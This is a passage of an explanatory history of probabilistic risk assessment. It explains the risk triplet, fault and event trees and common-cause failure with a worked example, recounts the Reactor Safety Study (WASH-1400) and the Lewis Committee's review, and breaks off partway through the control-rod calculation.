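# The history of probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power and aerospace

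## What a probabilistic risk assessment calculates

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complex installation will suffer a severe accident, and how much harm the accident will do, when such accidents are too rare to count. Analysts list the ways the installation can fail, work out which equipment failures and human errors each one requires, and combine the probabilities of those failures and errors to estimate how likely a severe accident is. The method took its modern form in the American nuclear industry in the 1970s. According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a lecture from NASA's Johnson Space Center (Boyer, 2018), the operators of every commercial nuclear plant in the United States now use it, as do engineers in aerospace, chemicals, transport and oil. Europeans and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) call it probabilistic safety assessment (PSA).

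The method depends on having much more experience with component failures than with accidents. Diesel generators fail to start often enough to provide statistics, but reactor cores hardly ever melt. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi added to the real accidents that could be counted, which raised the question of why a model was still needed. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wrote a report to answer it. One problem with counting is that a handful of accidents, spread over decades and over plants of different designs, gives at best a rough average for the whole industry. The operator of one plant can't use that average to work out which valve to worry about.

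### Three questions and a list

Analysts have to define risk before they can calculate it. One of the first things the Society for Risk Analysis did was appoint a committee to define the word. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the committee worked for four years and then gave up, suggesting that each author define it in their own way.

The definition that reactor analysts settled on came from two American consultants in the first issue of the society's journal. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a person who wants to know a risk is really asking what can happen, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be if it did. One answer to all this is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and the damage *x* that it does. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

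R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

So the risk of running a plant is a table with a row for every way things can go wrong. The American standard for reactor PRAs, which the NRC quotes in its 2013 glossary of risk terms, defines risk by the same triplet. Kaplan later added a row at the top for the scenario in which everything goes as planned, and advised analysts to write it first.

A table with thousands of rows is hard to read, so Kaplan and Garrick turned it into a graph. They sorted the rows from least damage to most and calculated the probability of each row's damage *or more* by adding the row's own probability to those of all the rows below it. Plotted against damage, these sums form a descending staircase, and a smooth line through the steps is the risk curve. On the logarithmic scales that analysts normally use, the curve levels off on the left at the probability of any damage at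 all and falls steeply on the right towards the greatest possible damage. The best-known examples come from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which plotted the yearly frequency of accidents against the number of people they would kill.

Many people define risk more simply, as probability times consequence. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (1984), a draft guide to using the method in regulation, did so three years after the triplet paper appeared. Kaplan and Garrick thought this definition misleading and preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. Suppose one accident kills one person once in 100 years, and another kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 years. Both products come to 0.01 deaths a year, yet hardly anyone would call the two situations the same. Summed over many scenarios, the products give only the average of the risk curve.

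Unlike single numbers, risk curves cannot always be ranked. If the curves of two designs cross, neither design is simply the riskier. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that a decision-maker might want to reduce the curves to one number, but warned that doing so loses a great deal of information. They also thought it was a mistake to ask what level of risk is acceptable, because no risk is acceptable on its own. People take risks to gain some benefit, and even a small risk is not worth taking if the same benefit is available more safely.

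### Frequency and probability

Kaplan and Garrick gave separate names to two ideas covered by the word "likely." A *frequency* is the outcome of repeated trials, a definite number that one could in principle measure, even if the trials happen only in a thought experiment. A *probability* measures a person's state of knowledge. To give it a scale, they imagined a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A person's confidence that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower is, by definition, a probability of 0.632. The same scale applies to events that will happen once or never.

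A coin shows how probability and frequency fit together. The chance of heads on the next toss is a single number. The fraction of heads in 10,000 tosses is uncertain, so the answer is a probability distribution over possible frequencies, in which the fraction is probably near 0.5, less probably near 0.4, and so on.

A reactor is like the second question. Imagine running one plant, unchanged, for millions of years and counting its accidents. The count per year would be a frequency with some definite value. Nobody knows the value, so the analyst spreads probability over the candidates, and the single likelihood in each triplet becomes a distribution over the frequency φ:

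R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}

The single risk curve then becomes a family of curves. For any given amount of damage, the analyst is 90 per cent confident that the true frequency of that much damage or more is at or below the 90 per cent curve.

Analysts get these distributions from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Kaplan and Garrick used the example of how often a turbine at one particular plant trips, or shuts itself off. The analyst first assigns a probability to each plausible frequency, based on general engineering knowledge and on similar turbines elsewhere. The analyst then multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing this plant's own record if that frequency were the true one, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Kaplan and Garrick called the revised distribution objective in the sense that two rational people with the same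 evidence must reach the same answer. The answer still depends on what those people know. In another of their examples, a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox would have said that reaching inside carried no risk.

The NRC uses the terms more narrowly. In its glossary, a frequency is the expected number of events per unit of time, usually per reactor per year, and a probability is a number without units. Kaplan reserved plain probability for one-off undertakings such as a mission to Mars. Results for reactors are therefore given as accidents per year, and results for spacecraft as the chance of disaster per mission.

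### Event trees and fault trees

To fill in the table for a real installation, analysts draw an event tree for each initiating event, the first disturbance in an accident, such as a pipe break or loss of power. The tree runs forward in time and forks at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure. Every path from the trunk to a tip is a scenario.

The NRC's glossary illustrates this with a parachute jump. If the main parachute opens, the jumper lands safely. If it fails, the jumper's survival depends on the reserve. Of the three possible paths, only the one in which both parachutes fail is fatal.

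To estimate how likely the reserve parachute is to fail, which the event tree does not show, the analyst draws a fault tree. It starts from the failure and works backward to causes such as a tangled canopy, a broken rip cord or a dead battery. The branches end at parts for which there are failure data. According to Boyer, engineers at Boeing and Bell Labs devised fault trees around 1960 to study the launch systems of nuclear weapons.

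Logic gates join the branches of a fault tree. The output of an AND gate fails only if every input fails, so if the inputs are independent, their probabilities multiply. Any single failed input is enough at an OR gate, where the probabilities nearly add if they are small. Another diagram in the NRC's glossary has two pumping systems. The first fails if pump A, B or C fails, and the second fails if pump D or E fails, so each has an OR gate. An AND gate at the top joins the two systems because pumping stops only if both fail. Twenty-one different combinations of broken pumps would stop it, but each contains at least one of six pairs (A with D, A with E, and so on), and any of those pairs is enough. Analysts call such irreducible combinations minimal cutsets, and a finished PRA is in large part a ranked list of them.

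Multiplying failure probabilities is safe only when the failures are independent, and much of the skill in an assessment lies in finding those that are not. Boyer gives the example of a spacecraft that leaks hydrazine, a toxic and flammable fuel. One fault tree covers the failure to detect the leak and another covers the failure to shut it off, but the same electronic controller appears in both. An analyst who treated the two failures as unrelated would assume the spacecraft had two separate protections, when a single fault could disable both. When the shared part is known, as it is here, the analyst includes it in both trees.

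Common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent components fail for the same reason, is harder to draw in a fault tree. It often happens because the components share a manufacturer, surroundings or a maintenance crew. For emergency diesel generators, the NRC lists bad fuel oil, plugged radiators and faulty bearings among the possible causes. Analysts rarely model each cause separately. They use past failures to estimate how often a component's identical counterparts fail along with it, then add common-cause failure as one more input under an OR gate.

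Shared causes can greatly increase the calculated probability that redundant parts will fail together. In Boyer's example, two valves that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. If 4.7 per cent of valve failures have a shared cause, the probability is 48 times higher. For three valves, the probability assuming independence is one in a billion, and the same correction raises it 47,000-fold. This assumes that a shared cause always disables all three valves. Boyer notes that a more refined model would reduce the corrected result by nearly half, leaving it still tens of thousands of times higher than the result assuming independence.

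### An invented plant with two diesel generators

A small example, with an invented plant and invented numbers, shows how the parts of the calculation fit together. The plant needs electricity to pump cooling water through the reactor core. It loses grid power an average of 0.05 times a year, or once every 20 years. It has two backup diesel generators. Either one can run the pumps alone, and each has a 0.05 probability of failing. If both fail, there is a 0.2 probability that grid power will not return in time to keep the core from overheating.

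If the diesels fail independently, the frequency of core damage is

0.05 × (0.05 × 0.05) × 0.2 = 0.000025 per year,

or 2.5 in 100,000. Only the first factor has a unit. The rest are probabilities, each conditional on what has already gone wrong.

Now suppose that a tenth of diesel failures have a cause that disables both machines. Each diesel's 0.05 splits into 0.005 for the shared causes and 0.045 for its own troubles. Both diesels are out if the shared cause strikes, or if each breaks down separately:

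0.005 + (0.045 × 0.045) = 0.007025

With this in place of 0.0025, core damage has a frequency of about 7 in 100,000 per year. The event tree has three paths:

| Path after the loss of grid power | Diesels independent (per year) | A tenth of failures common-cause (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel runs; core safe | 0.0499 | 0.0496 |
| Both diesels fail, grid power returns in time; core safe | 0.0001 | 0.00028 |
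| Both diesels fail, grid power does not return in time; core damage | 0.000025 | 0.00007 |

The total has nearly tripled, and shared causes now account for about 70 per cent of it. This changes what the owner should buy. If common-cause failures disable all three machines, adding a third diesel would cut the frequency only from 7 to about 5 in 100,000, compared with a twentyfold cut if all failures were independent. Halving the shared causes, perhaps by giving the diesels separate fuel supplies, would do slightly better, at about 4.5. Engineers call this kind of finding a risk insight, to distinguish it from the bottom-line number, which here is the 7 in 100,000 read as an estimate of the actual frequency.

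Insights of this kind tend to be more reliable than the absolute figures. In its 1984 draft, the NRC estimated that the uncertainty in estimates of core damage from causes inside the plant was perhaps a factor of ten either way, and greater for earthquakes and other external events. For the invented plant, a factor of ten would mean a range from 7 in a million to 7 in 10,000. The correction for common causes is small compared with that range. In the draft, the NRC advised placing more confidence in comparisons within one study than in the study's absolute figures, and said the method was not mature enough to test a plant's compliance with a numerical criterion.

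### From core damage to public harm

A real plant has many initiating events and thousands of paths. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage, which is the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year. A core counts as damaged if the damage is severe enough that radioactive material could escape and affect public health, even if the fuel has not melted. If the invented plant had no other paths to core damage, its CDF would be the 7 in 100,000 just calculated.

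A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage. According to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a web page for general readers, Level 2 takes each core-damaging accident and follows what happens to the containment, the steel or concrete shell around the reactor. Analysts examine, for example, whether the tubes in the steam generators rupture and whether the molten debris settles in a shape that water can cool. The answers determine the source term, which is the amount, type and timing of the radioactive release. Analysts have to carry the state of the plant carefully from one level to the next, because systems that made no difference to the core may matter a good deal to the containment.

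The usual summary of Level 2 is the large early release frequency (LERF). It covers large, rapid releases that happen before evacuation or other protection can take effect, so that people nearby might soon suffer radiation injuries. The NRC calls a containment failure early if it happens before people within a mile of the site boundary can leave. If the invented containment has a 0.1 chance of failing early once the core is damaged, and every such failure counts as a large release, the LERF is 0.1 × 0.00007, or 7 in a million per year.

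Level 3 extends the calculation to effects on people and land. Its results depend on the wind and rain, how many people live nearby, how fast they leave, and how farmers and others use the land. In an example on the NRC's page, an accident might give a person living near the plant a one-in-a-million chance of receiving a dose equal to a chest X-ray.

Only a Level 3 analysis produces the full risk curve of deaths or contaminated land that Kaplan and Garrick had in mind. CDF and LERF are closer to single points on a curve, since each is the frequency of crossing some threshold of damage. Two plants with the same CDF can pose very different dangers to their neighbours if one has a stronger containment or fewer people living nearby. A regulator who sets a numerical limit on CDF controls one of those points and has to control the others by different means.

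### Scenarios nobody has thought of

Every figure so far is a sum over the scenarios that analysts listed. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrased a critic of the Reactor Safety Study who would never trust such a sum, however careful the work. The critic argued that an analysis can include only a finite number of the infinitely many possible scenarios, and that the missing ones are the ones to worry about.

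They conceded the point about the method but denied that it counted against reactors, because any alternative to a reactor also needs a risk analysis, which will have gaps too. That is fair, but the gaps need not be equal in size. People have burned coal for a long time, and a new kind of machine may still cause more unexpected problems than an old one.

They proposed adding a row to the table, number N + 1, labelled "other". By definition it holds everything not listed elsewhere, so the list becomes logically complete. The objection that analysts have not thought of everything then becomes a question of what probability to assign to this row. Analysts always have at least one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in the row has happened yet, so they can use Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability as they do for turbine trips.

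Suppose that similar reactors have run for a total of 1,000 reactor-years without an unlisted accident (another invented figure). If such accidents came once in 100 years on average, the chance of a record this clean would be about 1 in 22,000, so the record almost rules out that frequency. If they came once in 100,000 years, the chance would be 99 per cent, and at once in a million years it would be higher still, so an analyst cannot use the record to distinguish between those two frequencies. By itself, the record shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the frequency is below about 3 in 1,000 per year, which is some forty times the invented plant's entire CDF. To arrive at a lower figure, the analyst has to rely on a judgement made before looking at the record.

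The category is useful because an analyst can no longer silently give the unknown a probability of zero, and a critic has to say how large the omission might be. But it has a frequency without a consequence, so the row has no definite place on the risk curve, and it gives an engineer nothing to fix. Kaplan and Garrick observe that the count of "other" accidents is zero at every plant, because any that had occurred would by now have a row of their own. An industry that had been surprised five times would thus have the same count as one that had never been surprised. A better guide to the size of the row might be how many past accidents anyone had listed beforehand.

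Analysts can also know too little about the scenarios they do name. Aven (2010) imagines a risk analyst in the 1970s who puts the chance that an offshore diver will develop health problems over the next 30 years at 1 per cent. The figure fits what was known at the time, but many divers later fell seriously ill. Aven also cites a liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger, Norway, where the estimated frequency of accidents killing 100 or more people rose by a factor of 56 between an assessment made before the engineering studies and one that used the engineering details. He proposes that analysts report the background knowledge and assumptions behind each probability as part of the risk itself. A defender of the triplet could answer that a wide enough distribution already expresses ignorance, though analysts have to suspect a gap in their knowledge before they can widen the distribution to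 account for it.

Practitioners disagree about how much a PRA's incompleteness matters. Boyer says that PRA is generally good at finding accidents in which component failures spread along connections that the designers intended, and typically poor at finding those that arise from interactions nobody designed. The NRC was less concerned in its 1984 draft. It acknowledged that PRAs left out sabotage and might miss other events, but judged that completeness was not the method's main limitation, given the number of studies already done and the operating experience behind them. The two judgements may be compatible, since Boyer's comes from people who build a few spacecraft and the NRC's from people who oversee a large fleet of broadly similar reactors. The NRC also noted in the draft that no experiment can check the calculated frequency of the rarest accidents. More reactor operating experience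 does little to remove this limit.

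## The Reactor Safety Study, 1972 to 1975

The first full PRA of nuclear power plants was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its document number. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, began the work in 1972. The NRC took it over when it replaced the AEC as regulator in January 1975. The AEC's leaders wanted to persuade the public that reactors were safe. The engineers they hired concluded that the danger to the public was small, but they also found that a core was far more likely to melt than the AEC had assumed, usually from causes that its rules did not focus on.

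### Design-basis accidents

Until then, American regulators had made little use of calculated probabilities. A reactor's designers listed the accidents that engineers thought credible, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe or the loss of grid power, and equipped the plant to survive these "design-basis accidents." *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) gives the example of a meteor strike, which was possible but not credible, so nobody had to design for it. The AEC also required wide safety margins and several layers of protection, the last of which was the containment.

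This approach gave no measure of how safe a plant was, which caused trouble early on at Hanford, in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The AEC's safety advisers, led by the physicist Edward Teller, wanted a zone around each reactor that excluded the public, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. The radius for a 250-megawatt reactor was five miles, and some of these zones extended beyond the boundary of the huge site. Wellock (2021), the NRC's historian, reports in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that in 1950 the advisers said they would be reassured by proof that the chance of a disaster was only one in a million.

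General Electric, which ran Hanford for the government, tried to supply such a number. In 1953 its head of statistics there proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each link and combining the probabilities. This is recognisably the idea behind PRA. Eight months later the company realised that it could not get realistic results. Its staff could not identify every path to failure, and their failure records did not suit the calculation. The statisticians and reactor engineers also did not understand each other's fields. General Electric kept trying, but conceded in 1964 that it had failed.

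### WASH-740 and its update

Meanwhile, the AEC had published an estimate of the damage a severe reactor accident would do. Congress was preparing to insure the public against such accidents and wanted to know how much it might have to pay. WASH-740 (1957), written at Brookhaven National Laboratory, assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water and that both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. It estimated that as many as 3,400 people would die and that property damage would reach $7 billion. The AEC could estimate the probability only by polling experts, and it settled on about one in a million per reactor per year. Some experts refused to give a figure because doing so would imply that the probability could be calculated.

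Opponents of nuclear power used WASH-740 effectively, and in 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update, hoping that newer safety equipment would improve the results. The update's results were worse because newer reactors were larger and held more radioactive material. Its worst case was perhaps 45,000 deaths.

The AEC looked for a probability to go with this number. Working from the sparse operating records, a contractor could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, or up to twice a year with 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10¹⁶ per year. At the lowest probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. (Bartel makes this comparison but misprints the probability as 10⁻⁶.) The AEC's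 staff decided the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) soon needed probabilities itself. In 1966 its advisers realised that the molten core of a large new reactor might break through the containment, which everyone had counted on to hold. The AEC responded by demanding more reliable emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that after that the industry could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that it was very improbable.

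Estimates of the probability of reactor failures varied enormously. General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down during a routine disturbance at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

### How the AEC came to order the study

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, a critic of the AEC's weapons tests, asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised him a new study. It gave the job to a few overworked staff with a budget of about $200,000, and they made no progress.

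A 1971 federal court ruling added to the pressure on the AEC by requiring it to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental impact statements. The AEC had been leaving out the worst accidents, known as Class 9, arguing that their probability was 1 in 100 million. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted to see the evidence for that figure. Saul Levine, an AEC engineer on loan to the Joint Committee, then suggested that the committee request a study of its own.

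In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan the work. Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision. Hanauer wondered in private, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The commissioners argued for another year over what Rasmussen should calculate. James Ramey, the most influential of them, remembered the failed update and did not want any estimate of deaths until there were convincing probabilities to go with it, but he did want a section comparing reactors with everyday dangers such as cars and aeroplanes. In 1973 a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for the update, and the AEC decided it had to release it. The update's estimate of 45,000 deaths was about to make headlines, so a new study that also gave the odds began to look attractive.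 That May, Rasmussen told the commissioners that the chance of a core melt with serious effects on health was about one in a million, and Ramey gave way. Wellock says this figure was based more on judgement than on method, since Rasmussen had not yet done much of the fault-tree work.

The published study describes the team as independent, with no direction from the AEC beyond a general charter. Wellock, drawing on an AEC staff member's notebook from the time, describes Ramey interfering in staff assignments. Rasmussen told Congress in September 1973, almost a year before the draft appeared, that he expected the results to be fairly favourable to nuclear power. This evidence helps explain how the team presented its results, but it doesn't show that anyone distorted the calculations, and the main result contradicted what the commissioners had heard in May.

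### How the team worked

Levine ran the project from day to day. Sixty people, plus consultants, worked on it for a total of 70 person-years, and it cost about $4 million. The team studied two plants, each the largest of its type then about to start up. Unit 1 at Surry, in Virginia, was a pressurised water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. Unit 2 at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, was a boiling water reactor. The team applied the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running in the United States by about 1980.

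Rasmussen's engineers had planned to rely on fault trees at a time when NASA was losing interest in them, disappointed with the numbers they had produced. The engineers soon found that fault trees were good for estimating how likely one system was to fail but poor at showing how an accident would unfold through several systems. To trace accidents, they adapted the decision trees that business analysts used and called them event trees. Wellock considers the combination of fault trees and event trees the study's key innovation.

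The engineers illustrated the method with a large pipe break. After the break, electric power, emergency cooling, removal of radioactive material from the air, and the containment can each work or fail, which makes 16 paths. But nothing else works without electricity, so the engineers could rule out about half the paths. Removing those paths also kept them from treating failures with a shared cause as independent.

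Reactors had not run long enough to supply most of the failure rates, so the team took them from other sources, such as fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical works. The top of the plausible range for a component's failure rate was typically 10 or 100 times the bottom. A computer drew values at random from these ranges and combined them to find the uncertainty for whole systems.

The trees yielded about 1,000 sequences that ended in a melted core. The team sorted the accidents into nine release categories for Surry and five for Peach Bottom, each with its own source term covering 54 radioactive isotopes. It used weather records from six typical sites and census figures for the areas around 68 sites, and assumed that people downwind would evacuate. It then calculated the health effects of 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population.

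Where data were lacking, the engineers relied on judgement. A strong earthquake might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling any one safety system, and melting the core would generally take two failures. The chance of both would be 1 in a million if the failures were independent and 1 in 1,000 if they always occurred together. The team used the geometric mean, about 3 in 100,000, with an uncertainty of a factor of 30 either way, and concluded that earthquakes added almost nothing to the total risk. It left out sabotage because it had no convincing way to estimate the probability.

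The Reactor Safety Study had also dismissed fires as unimportant without calculating their frequency. In 1975, a cable fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The team used how close that fire had come to melting a core to estimate the frequency of core melts caused by fire. The estimate was about 1 in 100,000 per year, a fifth of the total from all other causes. The team judged this to be within the existing margin of error and kept its conclusion.

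### Two valves at Surry

One accident sequence at Surry shows how the study traced a broken part to a release of radioactive material. Surry had a low-pressure injection system, a set of pumps and pipes for refilling the reactor after a large leak. The system could withstand 600 pounds per square inch, but the water in the reactor was at 2,250. Two check valves in series separated the system from the reactor, letting water flow towards the reactor but not back. If both valves failed while the reactor was running, water at full pressure would enter the weaker pipes, and the team thought the pipes would almost certainly burst.

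The reactor would then be losing water through a hole about six inches across, and the burst would have wrecked the system meant to replace that water. The break would also be in a building outside the containment, so radioactive material could escape without passing through the containment or its sprays. Because the joint failure of the two valves would lead to all of this, its frequency, about 4 in a million per year, was also the frequency of this kind of core melt.

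The accident was that likely because the plant's staff had no way to tell when one valve had failed. A valve could stick open, and the plant would run on the other valve alone until that one broke too. The team calculated that testing each valve separately every month would make the accident about 20 times less likely, with a probability of roughly 2 in 10 million per year.

The engineers put the sequence in Surry's second-worst release category. They assumed that releases in this category would begin two and a half hours into the accident, with an hour's warning for evacuation, and that 70 per cent of the core's iodine and half of its caesium would escape. The number of deaths would depend on the weather and the wind direction. The team estimated that the worst weather occurs less than a tenth of the time, and that fewer than one wind direction in a hundred leads to a very dense population.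 If those fractions apply here, this accident would coincide with both conditions less than 4 times in a billion years.

The valves accounted for only about 7 per cent of the core melts predicted for Surry, but half of the predicted releases in that category. An owner who considered only the frequency of core melt might not have thought the valves worth testing every month. *Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Erdmann, Fullwood and colleagues, 1977), a review for the electricity industry, called this sequence the most influential for the consequences of accidents in pressurised water reactors. It compared several valve arrangements that the NRC had suggested, found that they differed in safety, and identified a better design.

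The valves also accounted for nearly half of the probability of the worst category, but this was an artifact of the method. To allow for mistakes in sorting sequences into categories, the team added a tenth of each category's probability to the categories on either side without subtracting it from the original. Erdmann and colleagues pointed out that the 1974 draft, which spread the probabilities further, could count a single sequence at 122 per cent of its probability.

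### What the team found

The team estimated the frequency of core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, averaging its figures for Surry (6 in 100,000) and Peach Bottom (3 in 100,000). With 100 reactors, the chance of a core melt somewhere in the country would be 1 in 200 each year. The team thought the true frequency was almost certainly no higher than 3 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Experience could provide only a loose check. Commercial and military power reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, which suggested a frequency below 1 in 1,000.

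The new figure for core melt was 5,000 times the 1 in 100 million that the AEC had been using to justify leaving Class 9 accidents out of its impact statements. The AEC's figure could be defended as the chance of a disaster, since most core melts would not be disasters. The team estimated that a core melt would most likely kill nobody outside the plant, and that the chance of 1,000 or more early deaths was about 1 in 100 million per reactor per year. But engineers commonly quoted a figure of 1 in a million for core melt itself, which was 50 times too low.

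The difference came mostly from accidents that had received less attention. The large pipe break was the classic design-basis accident, and designers had worked hard to protect against it. At Surry, it turned out to matter less than much smaller leaks:

| How the accident starts at Surry | Frequency of the start (per year) | Resulting core melts (per million years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe break wider than 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
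| Break of 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 | 6 |
| Break of ½ to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Both check valves fail | 4 in a million | 4 |
| Loss of grid power | 1 in 5 | 6 |

Small breaks are more common than large ones, and the high-pressure pumps that deal with them were not much more reliable than the low-pressure pumps for large breaks. The last row of the table is an example of a transient, which is any disturbance other than a leak that requires the reactor to shut down. Its frequency is calculated by multiplication, much like that of the invented plant in the previous section. Surry would lose grid power 0.2 times a year, the backup system for feeding water to the steam generators would then fail with a probability of 0.00015, and there was a 0.2 probability that power would not return within about an hour. The product is 6 in a million a year. The backup system was less reliable during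 a power cut partly because Surry's two reactors shared one of their emergency diesel generators, which could serve only one reactor at a time.

At Peach Bottom, nearly all of the risk came from transients, which would force the plant to shut down about ten times a year. Even very reliable equipment for stopping the reactor and removing its remaining heat would therefore have many chances to fail.

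Human actions contributed substantially to these totals. Operator error, or testing and maintenance, was important in roughly half of the safety systems the team analysed. If a pipe broke at Surry, for example, operators would have to reset the emergency cooling by hand once the first supply of water had gone in, and human error accounted for most of the estimated chance of failure at that step.

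The team wrote that if the risks were as small as it had found, changes to the plants or the rules "may not be necessary, and could potentially be self defeating."

### The executive summary

Most readers learned of these results from a 12-page summary, which opened with the comparisons Ramey had wanted. Its graphs showed the risk curve for deaths from accidents at 100 reactors alongside curves for air crashes, fires, explosions, dam failures, hurricanes, earthquakes and meteors. According to the summary, the other events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. An accident at one of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people once in a million years, as often as a meteor would kill that many Americans. An air crash would kill 100 or more people every two years. A person living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of dying in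 a nuclear accident, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

All of these figures counted only early deaths, those within about a year of the accident. The graphs left out non-fatal illness, genetic damage and, most importantly, later deaths from cancer. A footnote explained that there were no comparable data on the delayed effects of other kinds of accident. That is a reasonable excuse for not drawing the other curves, but air crashes kill nearly all their victims at once, while radiation kills most of its victims slowly. The team's own estimates, given elsewhere in the study, show how much difference this makes:

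| Chance per reactor per year | Early deaths | Cancer deaths per year, for about 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | fewer than 1 | 170 |
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 460 |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 860 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 1,500 |

The accident in the second row would kill about 5,000 people over 30 years, but it would not appear on the graphs because hardly anyone would die early. The worst accident would eventually cause about 45,000 cancer deaths, in addition to the 3,300 early deaths. Averaged over all accidents, 100 reactors would cause 0.003 early deaths a year and about 2 deaths from cancer, some 700 times as many. The summary gave cancer deaths in a separate table, as a yearly number next to the 17,000 cancer deaths that would occur each year anyway among the 10 million people exposed. Even with cancer included, reactors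 would kill far fewer people than cars, which killed about 50,000 a year, but the claim that reactors were no more dangerous than meteors depended on leaving cancer out.

The notes under the graphs put the uncertainty at a factor of five either way on the probabilities of nuclear accidents and a factor of four on the number of deaths. The chance of 1,000 early deaths at one reactor could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 500 million to 1 in 20 million. These margins were narrow for events that nobody had ever seen, calculated from failure rates that were often far less certain. A review committee that the NRC set up in 1977 judged the margins too narrow. Wellock writes in *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short web history from the NRC, that the team stated its low probabilities with more assurance than the limited data justified. The summary also showed the reactor curve, which came entirely from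 a model, on the same axes as an air-crash curve that came largely from counting real crashes.

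## The Lewis Committee and the withdrawal of support, 1977 to 1979

The executive summary, which compared reactors with meteors, also led to an official review of the Reactor Safety Study. Morris Udall, an Arizona Democrat whose House committee oversaw nuclear regulation, held hearings on the study in 1976. In March 1977 he asked the NRC to have a group that included outside critics write a new summary, because he thought the old one misled people about how certain and complete the results were. Supporters of the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what companies would pay after a nuclear accident, had also used the study to argue for the act. Udall said in 1979 on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that this had troubled him.

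The NRC refused to rewrite the summary and instead offered a wider review of the study, its critics and risk assessment in general. Udall did not press for the rewrite, but he insisted that the reviewers concentrate on what the study did and did not show about reactor safety. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) published the resulting review as *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, with the letters at the back.

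Saul Levine, who had run the study day to day and now directed the NRC's research, recruited the chairman, Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Together they redrafted the committee's charter and drew up its list of members. Of the seven, Frank von Hippel of Princeton was a well-known critic of the study, Herbert Kouts had been in charge of reactor safety research at the AEC, and Walter Loewenstein worked for the electricity industry's research institute. The others came from the Environmental Protection Agency and from universities. A month before the committee reported, one member, Robert Budnitz, became Levine's deputy at the NRC. Lewis kept him on the committee, telling the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, that he did not believe in surrendering to people with suspicious minds. These ties to Levine made the review look less independent, but the committee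 severely criticized the study.

### The double verdict

The committee found the method sound, arguing that fault trees and event trees apply logic and so could not be called fundamentally flawed. The difficulties lay in the data, the statistics and the skill of the people who built the trees. Lewis and his colleagues wanted the NRC to use the method much more, especially to decide where to direct its research and inspections. They complained that the agency had neglected the most useful part of the study. The study had shown that small leaks, transients and human error mattered more than large pipe breaks, but three years later the NRC's priorities still did not adequately reflect this.

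The committee had much less confidence in the study's numbers. It found that the error bands on the accident probabilities were, in general, "greatly understated", and it could not say whether the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The study team had often borrowed pessimistic assumptions from the AEC's rules and had given plant staff little credit for improvising during an accident, which would have made the figure too high. Other weaknesses, such as the treatment of common-cause failures and the accidents that the team might have missed, would have made it too low. The committee saw no way to weigh these two groups of weaknesses against each other. It said that the study's error band, a factor of five, was too small, but it did not offer one of its own.

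None of the committee's seven members was an expert on human behaviour, and they admitted having no quantitative basis for their point about improvisation. They also suspected that the study had overlooked some accidents in which human error would have important consequences.

### Three control rods

The committee most sharply criticized how the team had estimated some common-cause failures. Operators stop a boiling water reactor by inserting control rods into the core, and the team wanted to estimate the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail to go in. It had data on single rods. The committee's results imply that one rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts (P₁ = 10⁻⁴).

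The team did not know how often the rods would fail together, so it calculated two extremes. In the lower model the rods fail independently. In the upper model, 1 per cent of single-rod failures have a cause that disables all three. The team then took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product:

- Lower model: P₁³ = 10⁻¹²
- Upper model: 0.01 × P₁ = 10⁻⁶
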